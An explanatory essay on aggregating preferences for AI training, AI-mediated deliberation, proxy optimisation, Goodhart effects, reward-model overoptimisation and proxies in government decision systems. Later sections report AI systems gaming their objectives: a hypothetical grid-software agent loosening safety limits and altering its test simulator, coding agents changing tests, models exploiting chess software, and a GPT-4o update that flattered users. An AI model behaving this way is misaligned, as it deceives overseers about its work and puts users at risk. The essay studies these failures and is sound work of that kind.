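| Comparison | People who choose the first reply | Reward model's prediction |
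|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair but the right averages: A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. Options with higher averages always get higher scores, so B scores highest. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score, so more data or a larger model wouldn't solve the problem.

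B may well be the better choice, since 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But B wins only because of how people rank C. If the 40 kept B first but ranked C below A, A would win by 160 points to 140, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's condition rules out this dependence on a third option. The 60 could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would give A 120 points, C 100 and B 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who supply comparisons therefore have an incentive to misreport what they want.

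The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of training on preferences contains some collective decision rule. It also notes Dai and Fleisig's point that the comparison with elections is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of outputs, which change during training. A developer who chooses which outputs people compare therefore also influences which ones win.

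Pooled comparisons have a further weakness, which Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose including this information makes the answer 1 point worse for each of the 80% who don't need it and 20 points better for each of the others. Including it improves the answer by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

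If the information were worth only 1 point to the low-income students, including it would mean an average loss of 0.6 points, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover average utility from comparisons alone. Training does rank options by average utility in some cases, such as when disagreement behaves like random noise of the same kind for every option. The Pell Grant example isn't like this, because the disagreement depends on who needs the money.

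Their partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each output, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of ratings scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When the model instead predicted a range and each reply was judged by the low end, that figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Developers who judge by the low end are still choosing whose objections count, but they are doing so openly.

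### A redistribution rule that won votes

Some researchers have first chosen a rule for making collective decisions, then trained a system to perform well under it. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system to win majority votes.

The investment game had four players. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 10 or fewer. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a referee divided it. If the referee divided it equally, a player would get back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin put in, so people had a reason to keep their coins and still take a share of what others contributed.

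The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained an AI referee to win the votes of these simulated players, tested it on real people, and repeated the process with the new data. The real players tried two referees for ten rounds each, then voted on which they wanted for a final block of rounds, with money at stake.

| Rival referee | Votes for the AI referee |
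|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times what she put in | 60.8% |
| Payment depends on the share of her coins that each player put in | 54.5% |
| An AI trained on simulated players who only maximised their winnings | 57.2% |
| People trained for about an hour as referees | 63.3% |

The winning rule mostly paid players according to the share of their coins they contributed, which helped those who started with little. It gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. When starting wealth was most unequal, the rule took 47.4% of the vote and had no reliable lead over the closest of the standard rules.

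These votes are better evidence than most surveys provide, because people had tried both rules, if only for a few minutes. But they are little evidence of how a majority would treat a minority with no bargaining power. The AI trained on purely self-interested players paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, who stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. A city's dialysis patients couldn't put pressure on the majority this way, because they have no shared fund to stop paying into. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities over minorities and suggest building protections into the objective. They also say their results don't support "AI government", and that elected people should decide which policies to carry out.

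### Drafting statements that a group can accept

In Koster's game, people could choose only between rules that someone else had designed. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) let people state their views in their own words. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

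About five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system then runs a simulated election with a voting rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The people rank the leading drafts, criticise the winner, and rank a new set of drafts written in response.

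The main experiments and a virtual citizens' assembly involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, and preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show how the system would do against professionals. The system's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

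People's opinions also converged after mediation. In the first main cohort, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such convergence, so mediation seems to have had an effect that exposure to other views didn't. The effect may not have required AI, however, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won.

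On average, the system gave minority views at least as much weight as their share of the group. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after criticism. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Because these figures are averages, a minority could do badly in some groups, so *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence in every deliberation.

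*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about what participants' rankings of the statements show. A high ranking could mean that people had reasoned their way to agreement, or that the system had found wording nobody minded. Changes of opinion are some evidence of reasoning, but a smoothly written paragraph can also change people's minds without giving them better reasons. The researchers suggest that users may endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement. Producing such a record could be a real achievement, but it wouldn't tell a council which budget to adopt.

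Tessler and colleagues also ran their virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses and no stage for establishing facts, and the system can't check facts. If everyone in a group believes something false about asylum law, the group's statement may well repeat it.

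### Several statements instead of one

A single statement may hide a disagreement that officials need to know about. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) used language models to write a short list of statements, each representing a different part of the public.

One method for choosing statements to represent a population is meant to guarantee that no sizeable group whose members agree with each other is ignored. If 100 people share five statements, each statement represents 20 of them. Suppose some possible statement, even one nobody has written yet, would satisfy a particular 20 people to a given degree. The method must then assign at least one of them a statement that satisfies her at least that much. It uses a language model to write a statement that suits a large enough group, removes the people that statement represents, and repeats with those who remain.

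Fish and colleagues proved that the method works if the model writes the best possible statements and predicts perfectly how people would rate them. They then tested it by collecting the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy, producing five statements from them, and assigning one to each person in a new sample of 100. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

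In a follow-up, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) call the earlier implementation "largely a proof of concept". They prove a weaker guarantee that allows for the model's errors and gets gradually worse as the errors grow. They also divide up the total length of the list, so that a view held by nine people in ten takes up nine-tenths of the space. In tests on drug reviews and an online public consultation about improving a city, their method did better than four simpler ones.

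This avoids forcing people into false agreement, but it leaves the final choice unmade. A council that publishes five statements about home nursing still has to adopt one budget.

Governments have used simpler tools of this kind for some years. Boehmer and colleagues report that Taiwan and Australia have made national policy with the help of Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's, and that the United Nations has used a similar system called Remesh in peacebuilding. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly interviewed some of these teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025). They found that the teams shared several mostly unspoken assumptions, and called for other kinds of participation.

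Governments have much less experience of letting a language model write the common position. Papers from 2026 still rely on the original experiments for evidence about the Habermas Machine, so an independent replication would be very useful. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts those experiments with a less favourable survey of 1,850 Germans about AI in deliberation, but that survey didn't test any AI outputs.

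### Values formed in office and in argument

All of these methods start by collecting what people think, but some political values may not exist until people take on a public role or argue with each other.

A councillor whose mother goes to the Station clinic may want it to stay open, but still vote to close it as a member of the health committee and think it would be wrong to let her mother's convenience decide. If the city had asked her at home what she wanted, it would have recorded the wrong answer for deciding the clinic's future. She may also have had no view on seven-minute appointments until a nurse told the committee what patients no longer had time to mention. If values are what people would endorse after reflection, and much of this reflection happens in argument with others, the city can't simply collect those values in advance.

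Because rankings leave out people's reasons, they hide what people could argue about. Edelman and colleagues point out that a record of preferences makes a disagreement over free speech look like a difference in taste, even if one group values free speech because it helps people find the truth and another would limit harmful speech to protect people's dignity.

*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) argues that democratic action depends on the roles people occupy, and that AI systems represent these roles poorly. When a judge passes sentence, her words have force because of her office, and she isn't expressing a private preference. But a language model learns from her ruling in the same way that it learns from an internet comment about it.

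In three open models, researchers used contrasting examples to identify patterns of internal activity that corresponded to honesty and to civic ideas such as role and responsibility. They then measured how strongly these patterns appeared when each model read about difficult decisions with no role specified. In one model, honesty scored 0.707 and civic role scored −0.047. In a later model, honesty rose to 0.905, but the civic scores didn't improve.

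I find the argument about roles more convincing than the measurement. The models were small and are now old, and low scores when no role is mentioned don't show that a model would give a councillor bad advice if told who she was. The scores for honesty and role also come from different sets of examples, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

The argument also has limits, because people come to a public meeting with many settled values, such as wanting pain relief and truthful doctors, and a city can learn about these by asking. Debate is also not always a good way to form values. The people who attend meetings tend to have time to spare, and confident speakers can persuade others to accept views they later regret.

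### Widening deliberation

One reply is that AI could help more people take part in these arguments without making the decision for them. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a conflict between including everyone, giving everyone an equal say, and having people think carefully. A referendum includes everyone equally but doesn't require anyone to deliberate, while members of a citizens' assembly do deliberate, but it has room for very few people.

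Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to include more people. A thousand residents could split into 100 online tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then across all thousand residents. Residents could read the statement at each stage and see where an objection had dropped out. Nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system trained to win endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions was faithful.

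AI can also assist a conversation without summarising it. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which one person in an online political argument had a chat assistant that suggested rewordings, which she could accept, change or ignore. Her partner reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.

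The Habermas Machine keeps its participants apart, which may help them speak frankly but gives them little chance to build trust or see what a decision would mean to someone else. It also doesn't settle who has authority to act on the result. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people may reject even a perfectly benevolent system if they don't recognise its rules as coming from institutions that represent them.

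However fast a system can summarise, people still have to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit on this kind of participation and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for people. A resident's representative could attend every meeting of the health committee, but if only the representative hears the nurse's evidence, the resident has no chance to change her mind in response to it.

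## What happens when a proxy is optimised

Suppose the residents do agree that they want a health service with short waits and staff who listen. The city still has no figures on listening, so it gives its AI system the sole objective of shortening waits. Everyone knows this is a simplification, but the system may still do some good by pursuing it. Several researchers have tried to work out when it will, and when pursuing the same objective further starts to do harm.

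### Why unmeasured goods run out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of features, such as short waits and attentive staff, and assume that people would like more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. *True utility* depends on all the features, but the system's objective depends on only some. The system keeps changing the world in whatever way raises its objective.

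They prove that if this process settles, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the process had settled while nurses were still spending two minutes of each appointment listening. The system could raise its score by cutting a few seconds of that and using the time to see patients sooner, so the process hadn't settled. The same argument works as long as there is any listening left to cut, even if the objective doesn't penalise listening.

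Optimising a proxy isn't always bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, that can add up to at most 5. True utility is *x* + 2*y*, but the system can measure only *y*. It raises *y* to 5 and lets *x* fall to 0, for a true utility of 10. This is the highest possible, because each unit of *x* would take the place of a unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much.

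The proof also assumes that every feature uses up resources. A feature that helps the objective, as listening may help reduce readmissions, needn't fall to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the objective. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The researchers tried every other pair of features as the objective, and each eventually led to net harm.

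### A worked example with two features

Neth has another two-feature example, which shows when optimising a proxy leaves people worse off than they were. To fit it to the health service, let *x* be how quickly clinics see patients and *y* how well staff listen. True utility is *x* + *y*, and resources limit both:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0, \quad y \ge 0$$

Each extra unit of speed or listening takes twice as many resources as the one before. The city does best by splitting its resources equally, which gives about 3.32 units of each and a true utility of 6.64, but the system maximises only *x*.

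Suppose the service starts at 3 for speed and 3 for listening. Neth doesn't assume any particular route to the maximum, but a system might first use up the spare resources and then start cutting into listening:

| Stage | Speed (*x*) | Listening (*y*) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Listening cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Listening cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
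| No listening left | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The service improves at first and gets close to the best possible. After that, each cut in listening adds less speed than the one before. By the end, the system gives up one unit of listening to gain 0.08 of a unit of speed, because its objective includes speed but not listening.

If the service had started at 2 and 2, it would have ended at the same values, but true utility would have risen from 4 to 4.25. So the same system with the same objective harms a fairly good service and slightly improves a poor one.

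Neth calls the condition that separates these cases *Actual Balance*. It holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. In the example, states without listening are worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but fails at (2, 2), where true utility is 4. Whenever it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

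Neth thinks the condition is plausible for the world in general, because things are usually at least somewhat balanced already. A council would have to judge whether it holds for each service. For example, patients who wait six months to see a doctor who ignores them may not have much to lose.

A weaker condition, *Minimal Balance*, requires only that the best possible state includes some of an unmeasured feature. This holds from both starting points, since the best state includes 3.32 units of listening. Maximising the proxy therefore can't achieve the best result, though it may still improve on the status quo. The city ends up 2.40 units below the best it could have done, so it would gain from including listening in the objective if doing so used resources worth less than that.

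Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, maximising any incomplete proxy lowers true utility without limit, provided that the unmeasured features can fall far enough. Suppose listening in the example could go below zero, with negative values representing rudeness and neglect. If its lowest possible value were −10, the system would push listening to −10 to gain another 0.07 units of speed, and true utility would be about −5.7.

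Neth objects that the features may have floors that prevent this, as the floor at zero does in the original example. Neth also objects that the theorem rules out any measure of true utility with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Actual Balance avoids both problems and requires only that people can say which states are better than others.

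These results all describe where the process ends, but not how long it takes. A city that reviewed its budget every year might never get past the second row of the table. Neth accepts this limitation but thinks it would be foolish to assume we will be dead before the harm arrives. Someone who could see true utility would stop the system as soon as true utility began to fall, but the city gave the system a proxy because it couldn't measure true utility.

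### Harmful objectives that pass a test

A cautious city would test an objective before using it. It could show the system a range of possible outcomes, compare the system's ratings with people's, and go ahead only if the two sets of ratings nearly always agreed. Cross and colleagues ask whether a catastrophic objective could pass this kind of test.

In their example, an AI system controls two switches on a railway where two trains are approaching a junction. Each train can go straight or turn. Turning slows a train, and if both turn, they crash.

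| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system's ratings match people's on three of the four outcomes, so it passes any test that allows 25% disagreement, even though the outcome it gets wrong is the one it rates highest.

How much this matters depends on the optimisation pressure. Cross and colleagues represent this by a number *k*, and one of their models of an optimiser gives each outcome a probability that depends on the system's rating of it, *g*:

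$$P(\text{outcome}) \propto p_0(\text{outcome}) \times e^{k g(\text{outcome})}$$

Here *p*₀ is the probability before the system does anything. If the four outcomes start out equally likely, the formula gives:

| Optimisation pressure (*k*) | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

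At low optimisation pressure, the bad objective is hardly worse than chance, because the system also moves probability towards the outcome people like best. As the pressure rises, the top-rated outcome becomes almost the only one that matters. The same happens when a system searches thousands of plans using a judge that is right about nearly all of them.

A stricter test would catch this objective, but Cross and colleagues prove that a strict enough test soon becomes impractical. If people regard no outcome as perfect, some catastrophic objective can pass unless the test rules out even a single disagreement. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so the test would have to rule out an error rate of one in 1,024.

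The result is less bleak if many outcomes are perfect. An objective that is sure to lead to the worst outcome must disagree with people about every perfect outcome, since otherwise the system might settle on one of those. If 300 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, a catastrophic objective would have to be wrong about at least 301 settings, or 29% of the total, and an ordinary test would probably catch it. However, the researchers call an objective catastrophic only if it leads to disaster with every kind of optimiser, so an objective that does so with only some kinds could still pass the test.

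When outcomes vary continuously, some catastrophic objective can pass any test that doesn't demand perfection. The objective can match people's values almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst possible state. Testers can improve their chances by deliberately checking that state. If the test always includes it, no fully catastrophic objective can pass, but objectives that lead to something almost as bad still can.

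Cross and colleagues also consider an objective that includes everything people care about but makes the wrong trade-offs. They imagine an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. It could still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many bad meals as possible. In general, the outcome can be as bad as the worst state in which no feature can improve without another getting worse.

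This sounds as though listing everything that matters hardly helps, but the size of the mistake makes a big difference. Suppose that in Neth's example the system values both features but gives speed too much weight:

| Weight on speed relative to listening | Speed | Listening | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
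| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A threefold mistake gives a total about 6% below the best possible. For this service, using a rough guess at the value of listening would work far better than leaving it out.

The theorems prove that harmful objectives exist, but they don't show that training would find them. Cross and colleagues admit that the objective with the spike isn't very natural, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values. To calculate the chance of disaster, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each objective, which their model doesn't specify. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, and a function with a spike at the worst state is probably more complicated than one without. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function, so this argument is inconclusive.

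### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much designers would have to tell a system to make its objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system achieves them. People want such objectives because they let a system find methods that nobody has thought of. For example, a designer could reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

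One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Engineers who noticed this could change the objective to forbid it, but there may be far too many other tricks to forbid in advance.

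Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe against two baselines. A system that knows nothing about the world or what people want is fairly harmless. A robot with random settings, for example, will probably fall over and stay there. A very capable system with a random objective would be much worse, since it might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two. Under their assumptions, a highly capable system can stay above the threshold only if its objective contains at least this many bits of information about what people want:

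$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{a}\left[V \log_2 \frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

*V* is the safety threshold, and *v* is roughly the value of pursuing a random objective. The part in brackets grows with the difficulty of identifying a single safe outcome. *a* is the highest chance that a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome if it tries. A safe outcome is no use if the system can't achieve it, so the designers need a list of about 1/*a* alternatives.

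If the threshold is 0.5, a random objective is worth 0.001 and a given outcome is achievable one time in a million, the formula requires about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Someone who picks the better of two outputs supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least four million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind. In the coding example, a full description of one possible future might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions. The theorem doesn't show which numbers are realistic.

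The theorem also assumes that a system that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because someone who knows why one blackout would be terrible can infer that another would be too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to systems that generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that this doesn't help much, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, the others probably are too. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The assumption may be the theorem's weakest point, since language models can apply what they have learned about human values to cases nobody has described to them.

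Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They consider a system that starts from harmless default behaviour and moves away from it only as far as the optimisation pressure allows. However little information designers can supply, some proxy, optimised at some level of pressure, gives better results than the default, though the law does not guarantee that anyone can find that level. In Neth's example, the system did good while it was using up spare resources and went wrong only when it continued beyond that point.

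These results concern a system that maximises an objective its designers fixed before it learned about its surroundings. With most AI systems today, developers instead train a model against an objective, then stop training and deploy it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything once deployed, and that nobody has yet established under what conditions it would be safe.

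### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

So far, the proxies have failed because they left something out or gave one outcome the wrong value. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four effects, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises briefly:

- *Regressional*: the proxy differs from the goal, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the biggest error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone.
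- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Cutting appointments from 20 minutes to 15 may remove only wasted time, while cutting them from ten to seven removes the part where patients say what is wrong.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other, as with wedding-ring sales and births.
- *Adversarial*: somebody exploits the proxy, as clinic managers do if they start the clock late.

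The regressional effect is the easiest to correct. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which a score is the sum of true quality *X* and independent noise *Z*, both with the familiar bell-shaped distribution. If the noise averages zero and a score is *s* points above average, then:

$$\text{expected quality above average} = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

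If quality and noise vary equally, a clinic that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. The city will be disappointed if it expected 10, but it was still right to prefer the higher-scoring clinic. With this kind of noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so optimising the score never does harm.

This changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 100 plans will be about 2.5 points above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Suppose also that the errors in their scores have a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Say one plan in 100 gets an error of at least 10 points, and one in 10,000 gets an error of at least 100. If a system searches 10,000 plans, the top-scoring plan will almost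 certainly have come first because of a huge error. If the errors are unrelated to true value, the true value of that plan will on average be little higher than that of a plan picked at random.

The outcome could easily be worse, because whatever causes a huge error in the proxy may also do harm. For example, a plan that turns sick patients away could cut waiting times more than any real improvement.

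El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the error, meaning the gap between the measure and the true goal. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimisation is useless for the true goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a *benign* case, in which optimising the measure remains useful. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, explain that the benign case tends to occur when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. For example, if a few plans really are a hundred times better than the rest, a search for high scores will probably find them.

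Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies. Knowing the tail of the error would require comparing the proxy with the true goal, which nobody can write down. They think the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, because the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. This judgement is unproven, since the mathematical results they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. But it is hard to dismiss, because the huge errors that would settle the question are so rare that a modest sample of plans would probably contain none.

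They also argue that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model size are limited. They treat this as a further source of error, but it also weakens the link between the theorems and real systems, because a system that pursues its objective imperfectly may stop short of the extreme states the theorems describe.

### Over-optimised reward models

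Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers optimise against a reward model, the proxy for human judgement in RLHF. Finding out when a rising score stops meaning better outputs would be expensive, because researchers would have to keep asking people for new judgements.

Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old.

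They optimised in two ways. With *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score better. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell as optimisation continued. The following formulas fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

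*R* is the gain in gold score. The distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the system's answers have moved from where they started. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly the answers improve at the start, and β how strongly the improvement reverses.

With best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in quality peaks at exactly half the distance at which it falls back to zero. But distance grows very slowly with the number of answers. If quality peaked at 100 answers, the system would have to choose from about five million to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula using up to 1,000 answers, then predicted the results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held. This is much better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

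Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal effect. The shape of the curves supports this, because ordinary bell-shaped noise would have slowed the improvement without reversing it. For example, a proxy may learn from normal answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen systems give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

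Some of the findings are encouraging. Larger reward models and more data gave better results and less over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, and it gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. The researchers compared only two sizes, so this doesn't show that much more capable systems would exploit the proxy no more than these did.

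They also warn that their experiment leaves out two kinds of failure. Their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curves might not hold for models that are. And because the experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth, it couldn't show what happens when people's own judgements are a poor guide to what they want.

### Flattery and cheating in deployed models

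People's judgements can be a poor guide because people tend to like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. According to OpenAI, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

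A thumbs-up is a good proxy for a helpful answer as long as the system isn't optimised to earn one. Once it is, flattering users may be an easier way to earn one than being right. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was a fairly mild case, because users noticed it and complained at once. A health service that made patients feel well looked after while giving them poor medical care could go on for much longer before anyone noticed.

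Other systems have scored well without doing what people wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Maier and colleagues describe a 2016 agent, trained only to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, that circled endlessly to collect rewards and never finished the race. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which language models had to beat a chess program. The models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, often exploited flaws in the game's software after inferring that they couldn't win by legal moves. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of coding agents that changed the tests for their own code to improve their scores.

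Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a system can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR didn't consider these figures robust. If a government used such an estimate to decide how much work to hand over, its decision could depend mostly on how the evaluators scored cheating.

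Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking have done little harm and that developers can usually fix the objective once they see the problem. This is good evidence that proxies are manageable while systems are fairly weak and people can check the results. It is weaker evidence about a system that shifts a city's health budget towards cutting waiting times, because the waiting-time figures would improve and the city would have no data on what patients had lost.

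## Proxies in government decision systems

Governments and health systems have for years used proxies to make decisions about millions of people, and official inquiries and researchers have examined some of the results in detail. A law or policy sets an aim, such as paying people the right benefit. Officials can't observe this directly, so they pick something in their records, use a rule or a model to turn it into a score or a sum of money, and act on the result.

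| System | Aim | What the records contain | Rule or score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US care programmes | Give extra care to patients who need it most | Insurance claims | Predicted cost of next year's care | Who gets extra care |
| Robodebt, Australia | Recover benefits from people who earned too much to receive them | Income for the whole year | Income spread evenly over the year | Who owes money, and how much |
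| Dutch childcare benefit | Pay eligible parents and stop fraud | Past applications, correct and incorrect | Risk score | Whose application an official checks |

Unlike the city's budget system, none of these systems searched for new ways to improve its figure. They did harm before any optimisation had widened the gap between proxy and goal.

### Medical cost as a measure of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one used at a large academic hospital, with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

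The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile. Cost was a reasonable choice of proxy, since sicker people usually need more care and insurers record what it costs.

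But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

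A standard test for bias would have missed this, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable measure. A more powerful model wouldn't have helped because, as Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

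Giving such a model more data can even make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine which risk factors a model should use. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are as sick as everyone else but go less often. Adding where they live to the model will make its predictions of their costs more accurate, but it will also make the model underestimate their needs.

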